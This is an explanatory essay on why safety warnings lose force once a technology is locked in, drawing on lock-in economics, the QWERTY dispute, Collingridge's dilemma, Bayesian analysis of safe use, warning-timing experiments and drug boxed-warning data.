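# Why safety warnings lose credibility once a technology is locked in

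## Lock-in and what makes a warning late

A safety warning is a claim that a technology can cause a harm its users or regulators have not allowed for. Some warnings come while the technology is still in a laboratory or in the hands of a few buyers. Others come after millions of people own it, firms have built their business on it and governments have written laws that take it for granted. People often doubt the later warnings more. They reply that the technology has worked for years without trouble, that nobody could do without it now, that somebody would have spoken up sooner, and that whoever is speaking up now must want something. How good these replies are depends partly on what happens to a technology as it spreads, which economists study as path dependence and lock-in.

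An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier choices, including small or accidental ones. A technology is locked in when so many people use it, and have built so much on it, that replacing it would cost far more than choosing differently would have cost at the start. Railway gauges are an example of both. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces the standard track gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches to the coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. Stephenson used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Later companies matched the lines they connected with, and more than half of the world's railway routes now have that gauge. Many engineers today would choose a broader one if they could start again, but they do not think the gain would repay the cost of conversion. Spain, which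 built to a different gauge from its neighbours, has not converted either, because doing so would cost an estimated 5 billion dollars.

### Arthur's model

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It is based on increasing returns to adoption, meaning that each person who adopts a technology makes it more rewarding for the next. This can happen because makers learn from experience and improve the product, or because, as with telephones, the product becomes more useful to each owner as more people own one.

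Arthur imagined people choosing between two technologies, A and B. Each person must choose when their old machine wears out, and keeps the choice for good. Half lean towards A and half towards B, and their turns come in random order. In the version that Puffert reproduces, someone who leans towards A gets a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B when nobody has yet adopted either. The figures are reversed for someone who leans towards B. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff for everybody. While the two are roughly level, people follow their own taste and the lead changes at random. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, however, even people who lean towards B get a higher payoff from A, and everybody from then on chooses A. The chance order of the early adopters therefore decides which technology wins.

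Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), had already worked out what this means for policy. With diminishing returns (hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out), a small tax or subsidy always shifts some choices, and the effects of early accidents fade. With increasing returns, a small tax no longer changes choices after lock-in, because the gap between the leader and its rival widens with every new user. In the paper's simpler case, where all adopters are alike, the first person picks whichever technology is slightly better at the time, the second has even more reason to do the same, and nobody adopts the rival.

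Lock-in increases the harm that a warning must lead people to expect before they choose a safer technology. Suppose two technologies do the same job. The safer one gives each new user a benefit of 10, plus 1 for every existing user. The riskier one gives 12, plus 1 for every existing user, but new users subtract the harm they expect from its hazard. Before either technology has any users, an expected harm greater than 2 is enough to send newcomers to the safer one. If 100 people adopt the riskier one before any warning comes, the next newcomer compares 112, minus the expected harm, with 10. The expected harm must now exceed 102 for the safer technology to look better.

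| Existing users of the riskier technology (the safer has none) | Payoff of the riskier, before the hazard | Payoff of the safer | Hazard must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| 40 | 52 | 10 | 42 |
| 100 | 112 | 10 | 102 |

Each new user of the riskier technology adds 1 to the harm a hazard must cause for a warning to change newcomers' choices, so the deadline for a warning depends on the size of the hazard. A warning about a hazard with a harm of 40 changes their choices only if it reaches them before the riskier technology has 38 users.

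The expected loss from a hazard is the probability people assign to it multiplied by the loss if it is real. If that loss is 80, the first newcomers will avoid the riskier technology once they think the hazard is more than 2.5 per cent likely. When the technology has 40 users, that threshold rises to just over 52 per cent. Past 78 users, even certainty about the hazard does not deter newcomers. With 100 users, a newcomer who fully believes the warning expects a payoff of 32 from the riskier technology and 10 from the safer one, and so rationally picks the riskier one.

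Yet if the 100 users all moved together, the newcomer could join them on the safer technology and get 110. Everyone is stuck because each person chooses alone. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis based their objection to Arthur on this point. According to Puffert, they argued that people can foresee better outcomes and have an incentive to bring them about. Whoever owns the better technology can sell it below cost to the first buyers and recover the money later.

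In the example, if newcomers fully believe in the hazard and 100 people already use the riskier technology, the owner of the safer one must pay the first newcomer a little over 22 to choose it, the next a little over 21, and so on down to nothing, for a total of about 253. If newcomers think the hazard only 10 per cent likely, the first payment rises to 94 and the total to about 4,465. So a warning that changes nobody's behaviour by itself can still matter a good deal if people believe it, because it lowers the cost of subsidising a move to the safer technology.

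The figures depend on returns that keep rising in a straight line. Arthur's working paper also covers the case in which the gains from adoption level off, where two technologies can share a market. If the riskier technology in the example stopped improving after 30 users, the bar would stay at 32 however many more people adopted it. The example also leaves out the cost to existing users of replacing what they own, which raises the bar for them.

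### The quarrel over QWERTY

The typewriter keyboard is a common example of lock-in. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David describes how Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to stop its typebars clashing, and how Remington took over its manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s Americans owned little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and makers with more sensible layouts were entering the market. Then the first teachers of touch typing adapted their method to Remington's keyboard. Offices bought the machines that trained typists knew, which gave new typists more reason to learn the same keyboard. It was cheaper for makers to change their keyboards than for typists to retrain, so between 1895 and 1905 the main rival manufacturers began to offer QWERTY too. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early, and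 on the wrong system. His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the cost of retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard was recovered within ten days of full-time work.

In reply, Liebowitz and Margolis's *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is the worse keyboard. Their *Reason* magazine article *Typing Errors* (1996) describes the Navy study, in which 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak gained 75 per cent in speed and 18 who trained further on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But the Navy team measured the two groups differently, in a way that cut the apparent QWERTY gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who held the patent on the Dvorak keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and, according to a later investigator, Earle Strong, ran the experiment in person. Strong carried out a more careful test for the US government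 in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new keyboard, and after that they improved more slowly than a matched group that kept practising on QWERTY.

Puffert's mixed verdict on the dispute seems fair. Liebowitz and Margolis discredited the dramatic claims for Dvorak, but they never dealt with David's mechanism, the typing schools that taught only QWERTY. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman still puts QWERTY about 10 per cent behind the alternatives. Later work has not settled the dispute. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) reports a laboratory test in which people went through sixty rounds of competition between platforms and never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a large head start. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argues that the layout was a deliberate and creative design,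 with a competitive and intellectual-property strategy behind it.

Much of the dispute over whether the market picked a worse keyboard is irrelevant to safety warnings. A late warning runs into trouble if replacing the technology is expensive, whatever its merits, and the critics have the better evidence on this point because Strong's tests of typists measured switching costs. Liebowitz and Margolis are sceptical only of cases in which people could have known of a better path and would have gained by taking it, but did not. They accept that people can end up on a worse path when nobody could have foreseen it. Many safety hazards are like that, since users adopt the technology before anyone has found the danger.

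Lock-in can affect more than typing speed. British railways went on hauling coal in small, outdated wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although Puffert cites an estimate that modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. The collieries owned many of the wagons, regulation protected their rights, and the railways would have saved little until most of the fleet had changed. The change came after the state nationalised both industries. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light-water reactors, a design he regards as inferior, largely to the US Navy's early choice of it for submarines. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, makes a similar argument about fossil fuels and adds that governing institutions develop alongside the technology and help to hold it in place. All three cases involve institutions rather than the individual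 buyers comparing payoffs in Arthur's queue, and the obstacles to acting on a warning are correspondingly larger.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge examined the same difficulty from the government's point of view. His 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* contains what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a society could easily control a technology but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow", a phrase from the book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In the worked example, the bar rises from 2 for the early regulator, who has no idea what the hazard costs, to 102 for the late regulator, who knows what it costs.

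Collingridge called the later condition entrenchment, and did not think it inevitable. Genus and Stirling stress that much of the book is about avoiding it. A society can keep several technical options open, prefer those with low fixed costs, build in small units, and continue looking for mistakes after the decision. He used the term "control cost" for the cost of correcting a wrong decision, and advised choosing technologies for which it is low. He also saw obstacles that have little to do with money. Firms and countries that compete to perfect one design stop looking at others, and experts committed to a technology shield it from criticism.

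The dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, separates the conditions for knowing about a risk from the conditions for controlling it and finds that the two do not always conflict. A new engine may burn fuel in a new way, but chemists already understand what comes out of the exhaust. The paths to disaster in nuclear power and civil aviation are hard to analyse in advance, but a small number of competent operators can build in many layers of protection, and the safety record has been good. The hard cases arise when researchers discover a new mechanism of harm in a product already in wide use. Scientists then have honest doubts about the finding, and onlookers cannot easily distinguish these from the doubts that firms raise to protect their interests.

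Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) also apply the dilemma to artificial intelligence in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. They argue that regulation should come early because AI systems are hard to correct once institutions have built them into their work. How far institutions have already done so is a separate question.

### Late for whom

A warning can be late because it comes after the technology has spread, or because it comes well after somebody had good grounds for giving it. Here, "late warning" always means the first, whether or not the evidence was available earlier.

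A warning can be late relative to adoption, late relative to the evidence, both, or neither. Haagen-Smit's discovery in the 1950s that car exhaust produces the smog of Los Angeles was late relative to adoption, since the city was already full of cars, but it was a new finding that nobody had withheld. Climate change reached the policy agenda late in both senses. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, scientists had known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and had confirmed that the effect could be large enough to matter two to three decades before it reached the agenda. Biologists who raised the dangers of recombinant DNA in the early 1970s, and accepted a moratorium while experts assessed them, were not late in either sense. A firm that hid a bad test result and disclosed it the week before launch would be early relative to adoption but late relative to the evidence.

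The more widely a technology has spread, the more serious a hazard must be to justify changing course, however honest the warner is. Delaying a warning once the evidence is available changes the payoffs only by letting more users join, but it gives listeners a reason to wonder why the warner did not speak sooner. Most listeners cannot tell when the evidence became available. They see a new warning about a technology already in wide use, and may blame the warner for delay even if the warner reported the discovery the week it was made.

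### Belief, trust and readiness to act

When people say that a warning has lost credibility, they may mean a loss of belief in the hazard, trust in the warner, or readiness to act. Belief in the hazard is how probable people think the danger is. Trust in the warner is how honest and competent they think the source of the warning is. Readiness to act is how willing they are to change their own use of the technology, or to support rules on it, because of the warning.

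These can change independently. A patient can think a doctor honest and able but mistaken about a particular drug. A householder can distrust a campaigner and still believe in the hazard after reading the test results. The newcomer in the worked example can be certain of the hazard, trust the warner entirely, and carry on, just as someone who thought the warning was nonsense would. Sales figures and usage statistics are therefore poor evidence of what people believe about a locked-in technology, because people can believe a product is dangerous without being ready to stop buying it. A warner who overlooks this may offer more proof, which will not help people who are already convinced but lack an affordable alternative.

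### The claim in four premises

According to Collingridge, evidence of harm accumulates as a technology spreads, which is a reason to expect late warnings to be more credible than early ones. Anyone who claims that warnings lose credibility after lock-in has to explain what outweighs this added evidence. The explanation has four premises, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. Safe experience lowers belief in the hazard. Safe experience is a record of use in which no harm has been noticed, and each uneventful year is some evidence that the technology is harmless. How much evidence depends on the danger. It is strong against a harm that would have shown itself at once. It is weak against a delayed hazard, one whose harm appears only years later or only past some threshold. The premise matters most if people draw the same comfort from both, which psychologists can test by experiment.

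2. Dependence makes belief costly. In the worked example the spread of the riskier technology raises the price of acting on a warning and leaves belief alone. The premise goes further: people who cannot afford to act find it unpleasant to believe, and so come to believe less. If that is wrong, lock-in should reduce readiness to act while belief stays where the evidence puts it.

3. Earlier silence counts against the warning. If the danger were real, the reasoning goes, somebody would have mentioned it before everyone bought the thing. The inference is sound to the extent that somebody was looking, could have found the danger and was free to report it. It fails for a newly discovered mechanism of harm, where silence was all that anyone could have offered.

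4. The warner's motives look worse after adoption. An interested warner is someone who gains or loses money, power or standing according to whether people believe the warning. A technology that nobody uses has few such people around it. One that everybody uses has competitors, litigants, regulators and researchers who might profit from a scare, and an industry with good reason to point that out, although its own denials are no less interested. The keyboard dispute offers a small specimen. Dvorak told the world that its typewriters were badly designed, and the critics who took the claim apart made a point of the patent, and of the $130,000 or more in research money that had come with it.

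## How years of safe use weaken a warning

A safe record is strong evidence against an immediate danger but weak evidence against a delayed one, so listeners should discount some late warnings much more than others. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much they should discount each warning. Psychologists have run experiments to measure how much people actually discount warnings.

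### What ten safe years prove

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the hazard is real divided by the probability that it is not. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hazard is real divided by its probability if it is not. Suppose that a user initially puts the chance that a product is dangerous at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and that a real danger would cause harm in 20 per cent of years. A year without harm then has a probability of 0.8 if the danger is real and 1 if it is not, so its likelihood ratio is 0.8. Ten such years multiply the odds by 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 0.107. The odds fall from 0.111 to 0.012, and the user now puts the chance of danger at about 1.2 per cent.

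Then a scientist issues a warning that is nine times as likely to appear when a hazard is real as when it is not. At the start, that warning would have raised the user's estimate of the probability of a hazard from 10 to 50 per cent. After ten safe years, it raises the estimate from 1.2 per cent to just under 10, roughly where the user began. A warning would need a likelihood ratio of about 84 to bring this user to 50 per cent. A user who remains fairly unworried after hearing the warning is therefore reasoning correctly.

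All this assumes that the harm would appear often and soon. The table below uses the same warning and the same starting belief of 10 per cent, and varies only when the harm would appear.

| If the hazard is real, harm shows itself | Belief after ten safe years | Belief after the warning as well |
|---|---|---|
| in 20% of years | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| in 20% of years, but never in the first seven | 5.4% | 34% |
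| in 2% of years | 8.3% | 45% |
| only after twenty years | 10% | 50% |

If a hazard takes twenty years to appear, the first ten years of use will look safe whether or not the hazard is real. Those years have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they should not make the warning less credible. A user who cuts their estimate of the probability that the warning is right to 10 per cent because no harm has appeared yet is making a mistake, and a serious one if the product is something like a slow carcinogen.

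Users seldom know which kind of hazard they face. Suppose the original 10 per cent chance that the product is dangerous is split evenly between a danger with a 20 per cent chance of appearing each year and one that needs twenty years to appear. Ten safe years almost eliminate the quick danger but leave the slow one about as likely as before, so the total falls only to 5.8 per cent. The warning then raises it to about 36 per cent. If the product is dangerous, there is now about a 90 per cent chance that the danger is the slow kind. After a long safe record, the main concern is therefore delayed hazards, about which the record provides no evidence.

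A hazard that harms 1 user in 10,000 each year has about a 0.1 per cent chance of harming any one person in a decade, so a user's own years of safe use are almost no evidence that the product is safe. Among a million users, the same hazard causes about 100 cases a year, and those cases can reveal it if somebody connects them with the product.

### Why the order should not matter

An ideal reasoner ends up with the same belief whether the warning comes before or after the safe years, because the odds are multiplied by the same two numbers in either order. In the example with the quick danger, a user who hears the warning first goes from a 10 per cent belief in the danger to 50 per cent, then down to 9.7 over ten uneventful years. A user who hears it last goes from 10 per cent down to 1.2, then up to 9.7.

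The timing of a warning can matter even to a careful person, for two reasons. One is that they may think a true warning would have come earlier, which is a separate argument based on the earlier silence, not on the years of safe use. The other is that the warning may already take those years into account. A drug regulator that issues a warning after reviewing ten years of reports has already allowed for the people who came to no harm. If it puts the chance that the drug is dangerous at 50 per cent, a patient who cuts that to 10 per cent because of ten years of safe use is counting much of the same evidence twice.

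Psychologists can test people against the ideal by giving two groups the same warning and the same record of safe use in a different order, then checking whether the groups behave alike.

### The button experiments

*The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) compared early and late warnings in a series of experiments with students. Each participant chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons, for real money. One button always paid $0.10. The other paid $0.13 but had a 1 in 1,000 chance at each press of losing $15 instead. The experimenters warned some participants, picked at random, about this risk before the first choice and told them there was no other way to lose money. The rest got the same warning after 50 choices and were told it had been true from the beginning.

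Research at the time supported three different predictions. Bayes' theorem predicts no difference between the groups. Studies of how people learn from their own results suggest that recent information counts for more, which would favour the late warning, whereas studies of memory and first impressions suggest that the earliest information does, which would favour the early one.

Sixty-two people took part in the first study, and the researchers left out four who lost the $15. The late group pressed the risky button 84 per cent of the time before they had any warning. Over the last 50 choices, when everybody had the warning, the early group took the risk in 44 per cent of choices and the late group took it 19 per cent more often. That result is weak, because chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in ten and researchers usually ask for one in twenty. The early warning might also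 have worked simply by keeping people from finding out how well the risky button paid. Participants saw only what their own button paid, so the early group, who had mostly avoided the risky one, had seen fewer of its 13-cent payments.

In the second study, with 67 people, the researchers showed participants after every choice what both buttons would have paid. Both groups therefore saw the same record, yet the gap between them got bigger. In the second half, the early group took the risk in 53 per cent of choices and the late group in 80 per cent, a difference that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred.

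The third study is the most informative about delayed hazards. The $15 loss, if incurred, was deducted only at the end of the session, so the risky button paid 13 cents every time, whether or not the loss had already occurred. Fifty good payments carried no information about the loss, yet the late group took the risk in 71 per cent of later choices, against 46 per cent for the early group. Because nobody saw the loss during play, the analysis could include all 46 participants, which removed the worry that excluding participants who incurred the loss had distorted the earlier results.

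Even in the first two studies, the safe record was very weak evidence against the warning. If the warning was true, a person still had a 95 per cent chance of getting through 50 risky presses without a loss. Someone who initially gave the warning a 50 per cent chance of being true should have lowered that estimate to just under 49 per cent after 50 such presses without a loss. The late group behaved as if they had learned far more from those presses.

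The experiments recorded which button people pressed but not what they believed. The warning gave the exact odds, and a participant who received it late could have believed it fully and still carried on. So the results show more clearly that people became less ready to act than that they became less convinced of the hazard.

It is also debatable whether the late group did anything wrong. The risky button paid about 11.5 cents a press on average, 15 per cent more than the safe one, but over 100 presses it carried roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one $15 loss. A person who cared only about the average would press it every time. In another experiment, Barron and colleagues gave 50 people a full description of both options and had them make one decision covering 100 plays. Only 28 per cent picked the risky option when they had to choose one button for all the plays, and when they could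 divide the plays, they gave it 24 per cent of them. On that measure, the early warning brought people closer to what fully informed people chose. But even the early groups took the risk about twice as often as those who had only read about it, because collecting 13 cents over and over makes a gamble look better than a description of it does.

### Discounting the warning and repeating old choices

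Barron and colleagues then pooled the first three studies, 166 people in all, to find out why the late group kept taking the risk. People tended to repeat their earlier choices. The researchers estimated that the chance of a risky press was about 87 per cent after five risky presses in a row and about 20 per cent after five safe ones. The late group had made a long run of risky choices before the warning, so habit explained some of the gap. It accounted for about 80 per cent of the gap at the first choice after the warning, but it wore off quickly. Over the whole second half, it accounted for between 10 and 30 per cent, depending on how the researchers measured it.

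They attributed the other 70 to 90 per cent to the weight each group gave the warning itself, but repetition also accounts for much of that share. The basic difference in willingness to press the risky button was only about 7 percentage points. It grew to an average of between 17 and 21 because each extra press made the next more likely. On these figures, giving the warning less weight directly produced about a third of the total gap, and repetition amplified that difference to produce the rest. Giving a warning slightly less weight can lead to a large difference in behaviour when people face the same choice every day.

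The pattern in the data seems too large to be explained by the late group coming to regard 13 cents as normal and so feeling 10 cents as a loss. Standard models of that effect produced a difference of at most about 10 percentage points, and the observed pattern was six to nine times larger.

In the fourth study, 60 people spent the first half only watching what the two buttons paid, then made 50 choices for money. Here, the timing of the warning made no significant difference. People warned at the start still took the risk in 77 per cent of choices, far more than the groups warned early in the other studies. Barron and colleagues concluded that a warning works best when people are about to start choosing. By that reasoning, sex education should come at or shortly before the age when teenagers begin to make the decisions it concerns. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from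 an early warning, but it suggests that people may forget or set aside a warning about a technology they cannot use yet.

### Experiments with other results

In *What influences the impact of warning labels in decisions from description-plus-experience*, Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2017) predicted that a warning label would be less effective the more experience people had before seeing it. At first, they found that the amount of earlier experience made no difference. The labels sometimes led people to take more risk, and a label shown briefly had the same effect as one that stayed on the screen throughout.

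In their later work, *Timing of descriptions shapes experience‐based risky choice* (2021), Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and Harvey ran three experiments in which descriptions of the risks changed behaviour more when people had little experience than when they had a lot, as Barron and colleagues had reported. But when the researchers also showed what the option not taken would have paid, the descriptions had more effect on people with more experience. This is hard to reconcile with Barron and colleagues' second study, which showed the payments from both options and produced the widest gap of all.

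Users of a locked-in technology rarely see how they would have fared with its rival, since hardly anybody around them uses it. Their situation resembles the laboratory condition in which long experience weakened the effect of the descriptions. The resemblance would be weaker for a product with several close substitutes, where people can compare their experiences.

*Better early than never* reports the largest experiments, three with a total of 1,037 people. Descriptions of the options had more influence when they came before experience than when they came after it. Experience also swayed people when it could add no information to the description. Participants gained this experience by sampling the options. If sampling alone is enough for order to matter, Barron and colleagues may have found no effect among their 60 onlookers because the group was small. Even with the University College London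 results against it, the direction of the effect is reasonably well supported, but its size clearly depends on details of the task that warners cannot control.

Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues (2026), in *Warning*, examine the finding that an informative warning can backfire. Their model assumes that a warning draws attention to the behaviour it warns against, that this behaviour is often rewarding, as texting at the wheel is for a driver who gets away with it, and that people who learn from their own results give too little weight to rare outcomes. So a person who had never thought of doing something hears a warning about it, tries it, enjoys it, usually comes to no harm and does it again. The model predicts an immediate backfire when people would hardly have considered the behaviour without the warning. When the chance of a loss is low, it also predicts that people will take the risk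 more often as they gain experience. Tests with risky clicks on a screen, and then with more complex tasks about danger zones and misinformation, supported the model.

On this account, an immediate backfire should be less of a problem for a late warning than for an early one. An early warning may introduce many people to an obscure product, but people already know about a technology they use every day. Experience can still weaken a late warning, because people who cut back at first may return to their old habits as months pass without an accident.

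A delay between the warning and the purchase can also reverse the warning's effect. In the experiments in *Warnings Can Backfire Over Time*, people saw advertisements for products such as cigarettes or artificial sweeteners, some with a warning about side effects. When people bought immediately, those who had seen the warning bought less than those who had seen only the benefits. They bought more when the product would arrive three months later, or when they bought two weeks after seeing the advertisement. A warning that lists a familiar product's drawbacks may therefore lose its force, or even increase sales, by the time people next buy the product.

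### New and existing patients

Medicines provide a test outside the laboratory, because regulators sometimes add a serious warning to a drug that many patients already take and others are about to start. If safe experience weakens warnings, new patients should respond more strongly to the warning than existing ones.

Barron and colleagues cite cisapride, a heartburn drug that went on sale in the United States in 1993. It could disturb the heart's rhythm in patients who took certain other medicines or had certain illnesses. In 1995, after 61 reports of trouble, including four deaths, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered a boxed warning, its strongest kind. Barron and colleagues say that use then fell by 17 per cent among first-time users and rose by 2 per cent among repeat users.

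The source they give for those figures is *Contraindicated use of cisapride* (2000). In it, Smalley, Shatin and colleagues examined whether patients at risk stopped getting the drug after June 1998, when the FDA added to the boxed warning and the manufacturer wrote to health professionals. At two managed-care organisations and one state Medicaid programme, cisapride was contraindicated for 26, 30 and 60 per cent of users in the year before the change, and for 24, 28 and 58 per cent in the year after. Smalley and colleagues concluded that the FDA's action had made no material difference, though the total number of patients on the drug fell from 24,840 to 22,459.

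Smalley and colleagues also found only minor reductions in dangerous use among new patients. This counts against cisapride as an example of safe experience weakening a warning, because new patients had no safe experience with the drug, yet doctors went on prescribing it to people it could kill. Whatever kept the warning from working affected first prescriptions as well as repeat ones.

*Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* reports a better response among managed-care patients. Prescriptions for cisapride that overlapped with one for a forbidden medicine fell by 15 per cent after a warning in October 1995 and by a further 30 per cent after June 1998. But only about 3.7 per cent of cisapride prescriptions overlapped in this way, so a 30 per cent cut removes about one prescription in a hundred, similar to the two patients in a hundred that Smalley and colleagues found. The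 warnings did not solve the problem. By the end of 1999 there had been 341 reports of heart-rhythm abnormalities linked to cisapride, including 80 deaths. The manufacturer decided to take the drug off the general US market in July 2000, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride* (2000).

Montelukast, an asthma drug on the market since 1998, is a much better example. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning about depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) tracked the insurance claims of roughly 600,000 to 750,000 American asthma patients a month. New prescriptions immediately fell by nearly 30 per cent, from about 5.8 to about 4.1 a month for every 1,000 patients not on the drug, and stayed down. But the share of patients taking montelukast fell by only about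 5 per cent in two years.

Existing patients may have reacted even less than that 5 per cent suggests. The number of patients starting the drug each month fell by more than one per 1,000, while the downward turn in total use was 0.9 per 1,000 a month. The drop in new patients is large enough to explain the whole decline, even if nobody already taking montelukast stopped because of the warning. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, a paper on anaemia drugs for cancer patients, cites earlier research with the same pattern, in which public health advisories affected new use but not existing use.

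This pattern could arise even if the existing patients reasoned well, because people differ in how susceptible they are to a side effect and each patient's own record is good evidence about that patient. Suppose a drug causes depression in 5 per cent of people, always within the first few months. Someone who has taken it for five years without becoming depressed can safely ignore the warning, but it still matters to someone about to start. Shanmugam and colleagues mention that patients without side effects may have judged the benefits to be greater than the risks. They also mention that some patients may not have known about the warning or may have had few alternatives, and that the evidence that montelukast causes psychiatric harm is mixed. The warning also coincided with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, although the use of comparable asthma drugs kept rising.

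People can take this reasoning too far. Barron and colleagues mention research suggesting that some people who have unprotected sex without a pregnancy conclude that they are infertile, when they have just been lucky. They also point to product recalls, where personal susceptibility matters less. Response rates are often as low as 5 to 10 per cent, and they fall the longer people have owned the product, even after allowing for how long the product lasts and how easily the company can reach owners.

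### Familiarity and perceived risk

Research on warnings for ordinary things such as power tools, swimming pools and cleaning products predates the button experiments. Conzola's 2003 dissertation, *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, reviews studies which repeatedly found that people familiar with a product saw less danger in it and were less likely to notice, read or obey its warnings. When Wogalter, Desaulniers and Brelsford asked students to rate 72 products in 1986, familiarity and willingness to read a warning had a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Most of that link disappeared once the researchers allowed for how dangerous people thought each product was, which suggests that familiarity discourages people from reading warnings mainly by making products seem safe.

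Familiarity does not always weaken a warning. In an experiment by Godfrey and colleagues, it made people less likely to look for a warning on mild products such as washing-up liquid, but had no significant effect for pesticides or turpentine. In a study of cigarette warnings, smokers and non-smokers found them equally believable, and in another, smokers remembered more of the warnings' content. Years of publicity about smoking may explain these results, as the researcher who tested believability suggested. If so, a product's reputation for danger can survive a lot of apparently safe use.

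Much of this evidence is correlational, and the causation could be reversed, since people who think a product is safe are more likely to use it. Barron and colleagues cite a survey in which people who had drunk alcohol rated the risk of a car accident from drinking lower than people who never had. Drinking may have reassured them, or they may have drunk because they were already less worried.

Conzola gives three explanations for the familiarity effect, taken from the safety researcher David DeJoy. The first is benign experience, in which people use something without trouble and become less concerned about it. The second is that experienced users work from memory and do not consult the label. The third is habituation, in which people stop noticing a warning they see every day. Only benign experience lowers belief in the hazard. In the other two cases people never take the warning in, so a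 new format or a direct conversation might be enough to get it across. Experienced users can also know the safety instructions and still not follow them. In an experiment by Zeitlin with electric chainsaws, people who had used a chainsaw before were less likely to follow the instructions than those who had not, but they recognised them just as well afterwards.

People can also feel familiar with a product they have hardly used. One study that Conzola describes found a correlation of only 0.28 between how familiar people felt with products and how much time they spent in contact with them. In Conzola's own experiments, people who saw more advertisements for a product felt they knew it better. They also tended to rate it as safer, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the advertisements did not affect how much of the warning they remembered.

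A recent experiment found no evidence that familiarity with AI chatbots weakens a warning about them. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 American adults either a one-line disclaimer or a set of cards explaining the risks of using chatbots for health questions. The cards lowered average trust in the chatbots from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. The drop was no smaller among people who said they were familiar with chatbots or used them often. It was smaller among those who did better on two questions about AI, but they had trusted chatbots less to begin with. Some participants did compare the warning with their own experience, and one objected that its examples were much worse than any AI they had used. The researchers measured trust in the same session, however, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would last through another month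 of answers that seemed good.

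## How dependence on a technology makes a warning costly to believe

Some asthma patients probably stayed on montelukast after its boxed warning because it had done them no harm, and others because they had no good alternative. Some of those without an alternative may have fully believed the warning and taken the drug anyway. Others may have found it so unpleasant to think that a medicine they needed might harm them that they decided the warning was exaggerated. Only this last group fits the premise that dependence makes a warning hard to accept.

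### Four reasons for carrying on

Switching costs make people less ready to act on a warning without making them doubt it. Someone who fully believes a warning is still right to keep a product if replacing it would cost more than the harm they expect from it.

Status quo preference is a tendency to favor the current arrangement because it is current, beyond what the cost of switching would explain. It can keep people using a product even when the replacement is free.

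Motivated disbelief means lowering one's estimate of a danger because of what one would have to do about it. People who do this often lose trust in the warner too, since judging the warner dishonest or incompetent gives them a reason to dismiss the warning.

Organised interests can also fund research to create doubt. If a manufacturer publishes only reassuring results, people may reason well from them and still reach the wrong answer. Suppose a warning has led a listener to think a danger is 50 per cent likely to be real. The manufacturer then commissions six studies, each of which would detect a real danger half the time and would never report a false one. If the danger is real, about three studies find it, and the manufacturer publishes the other three. A listener who thinks those three are the only studies halves the odds of danger once for each study and ends at about 11 per cent. Anyone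 who saw all six would be certain of the danger.

| Reason for carrying on | Belief in the hazard | Trust in the warner | Readiness to act | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching costs | unchanged | unchanged | lower | a cheap substitute |
| Status quo preference | mostly unchanged | unchanged | lower | making the safer option the default |
| Motivated disbelief | lower | often lower | lower | a remedy that people can afford or approve of |
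| Paid-for doubt | lower | often lower | lower | publishing all the research and who paid for it |

Besides raising the cost of switching, lock-in gives the manufacturer more sales to protect and more money to protect them with.

### When a false belief costs nothing

Lock-in could also encourage motivated disbelief, because the more expensive a technology is to replace, the less people lose by wrongly dismissing a warning about it. Suppose a household heater has a suspected fault that would cost its owner 1,000 dollars if real. The evidence supports a 60 per cent probability that it is, so the expected loss is 600 dollars. If a safe heater costs 50 dollars, an owner who wrongly dismisses the warning is 550 dollars worse off on average. If it costs 590 dollars, they are only 10 dollars worse off. If it costs 2,000 dollars, the owner is better off keeping the old heater whatever they believe,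 so dismissing the warning costs them nothing and spares them the worry.

The owners as a group still lose money by this mistake. If a city could replace every heater for 200 dollars each by buying in bulk, each household would gain 400 dollars on average. Owners who have convinced themselves there is no danger will vote against the scheme, and because one vote rarely decides the outcome, each has little reason to think harder about it.

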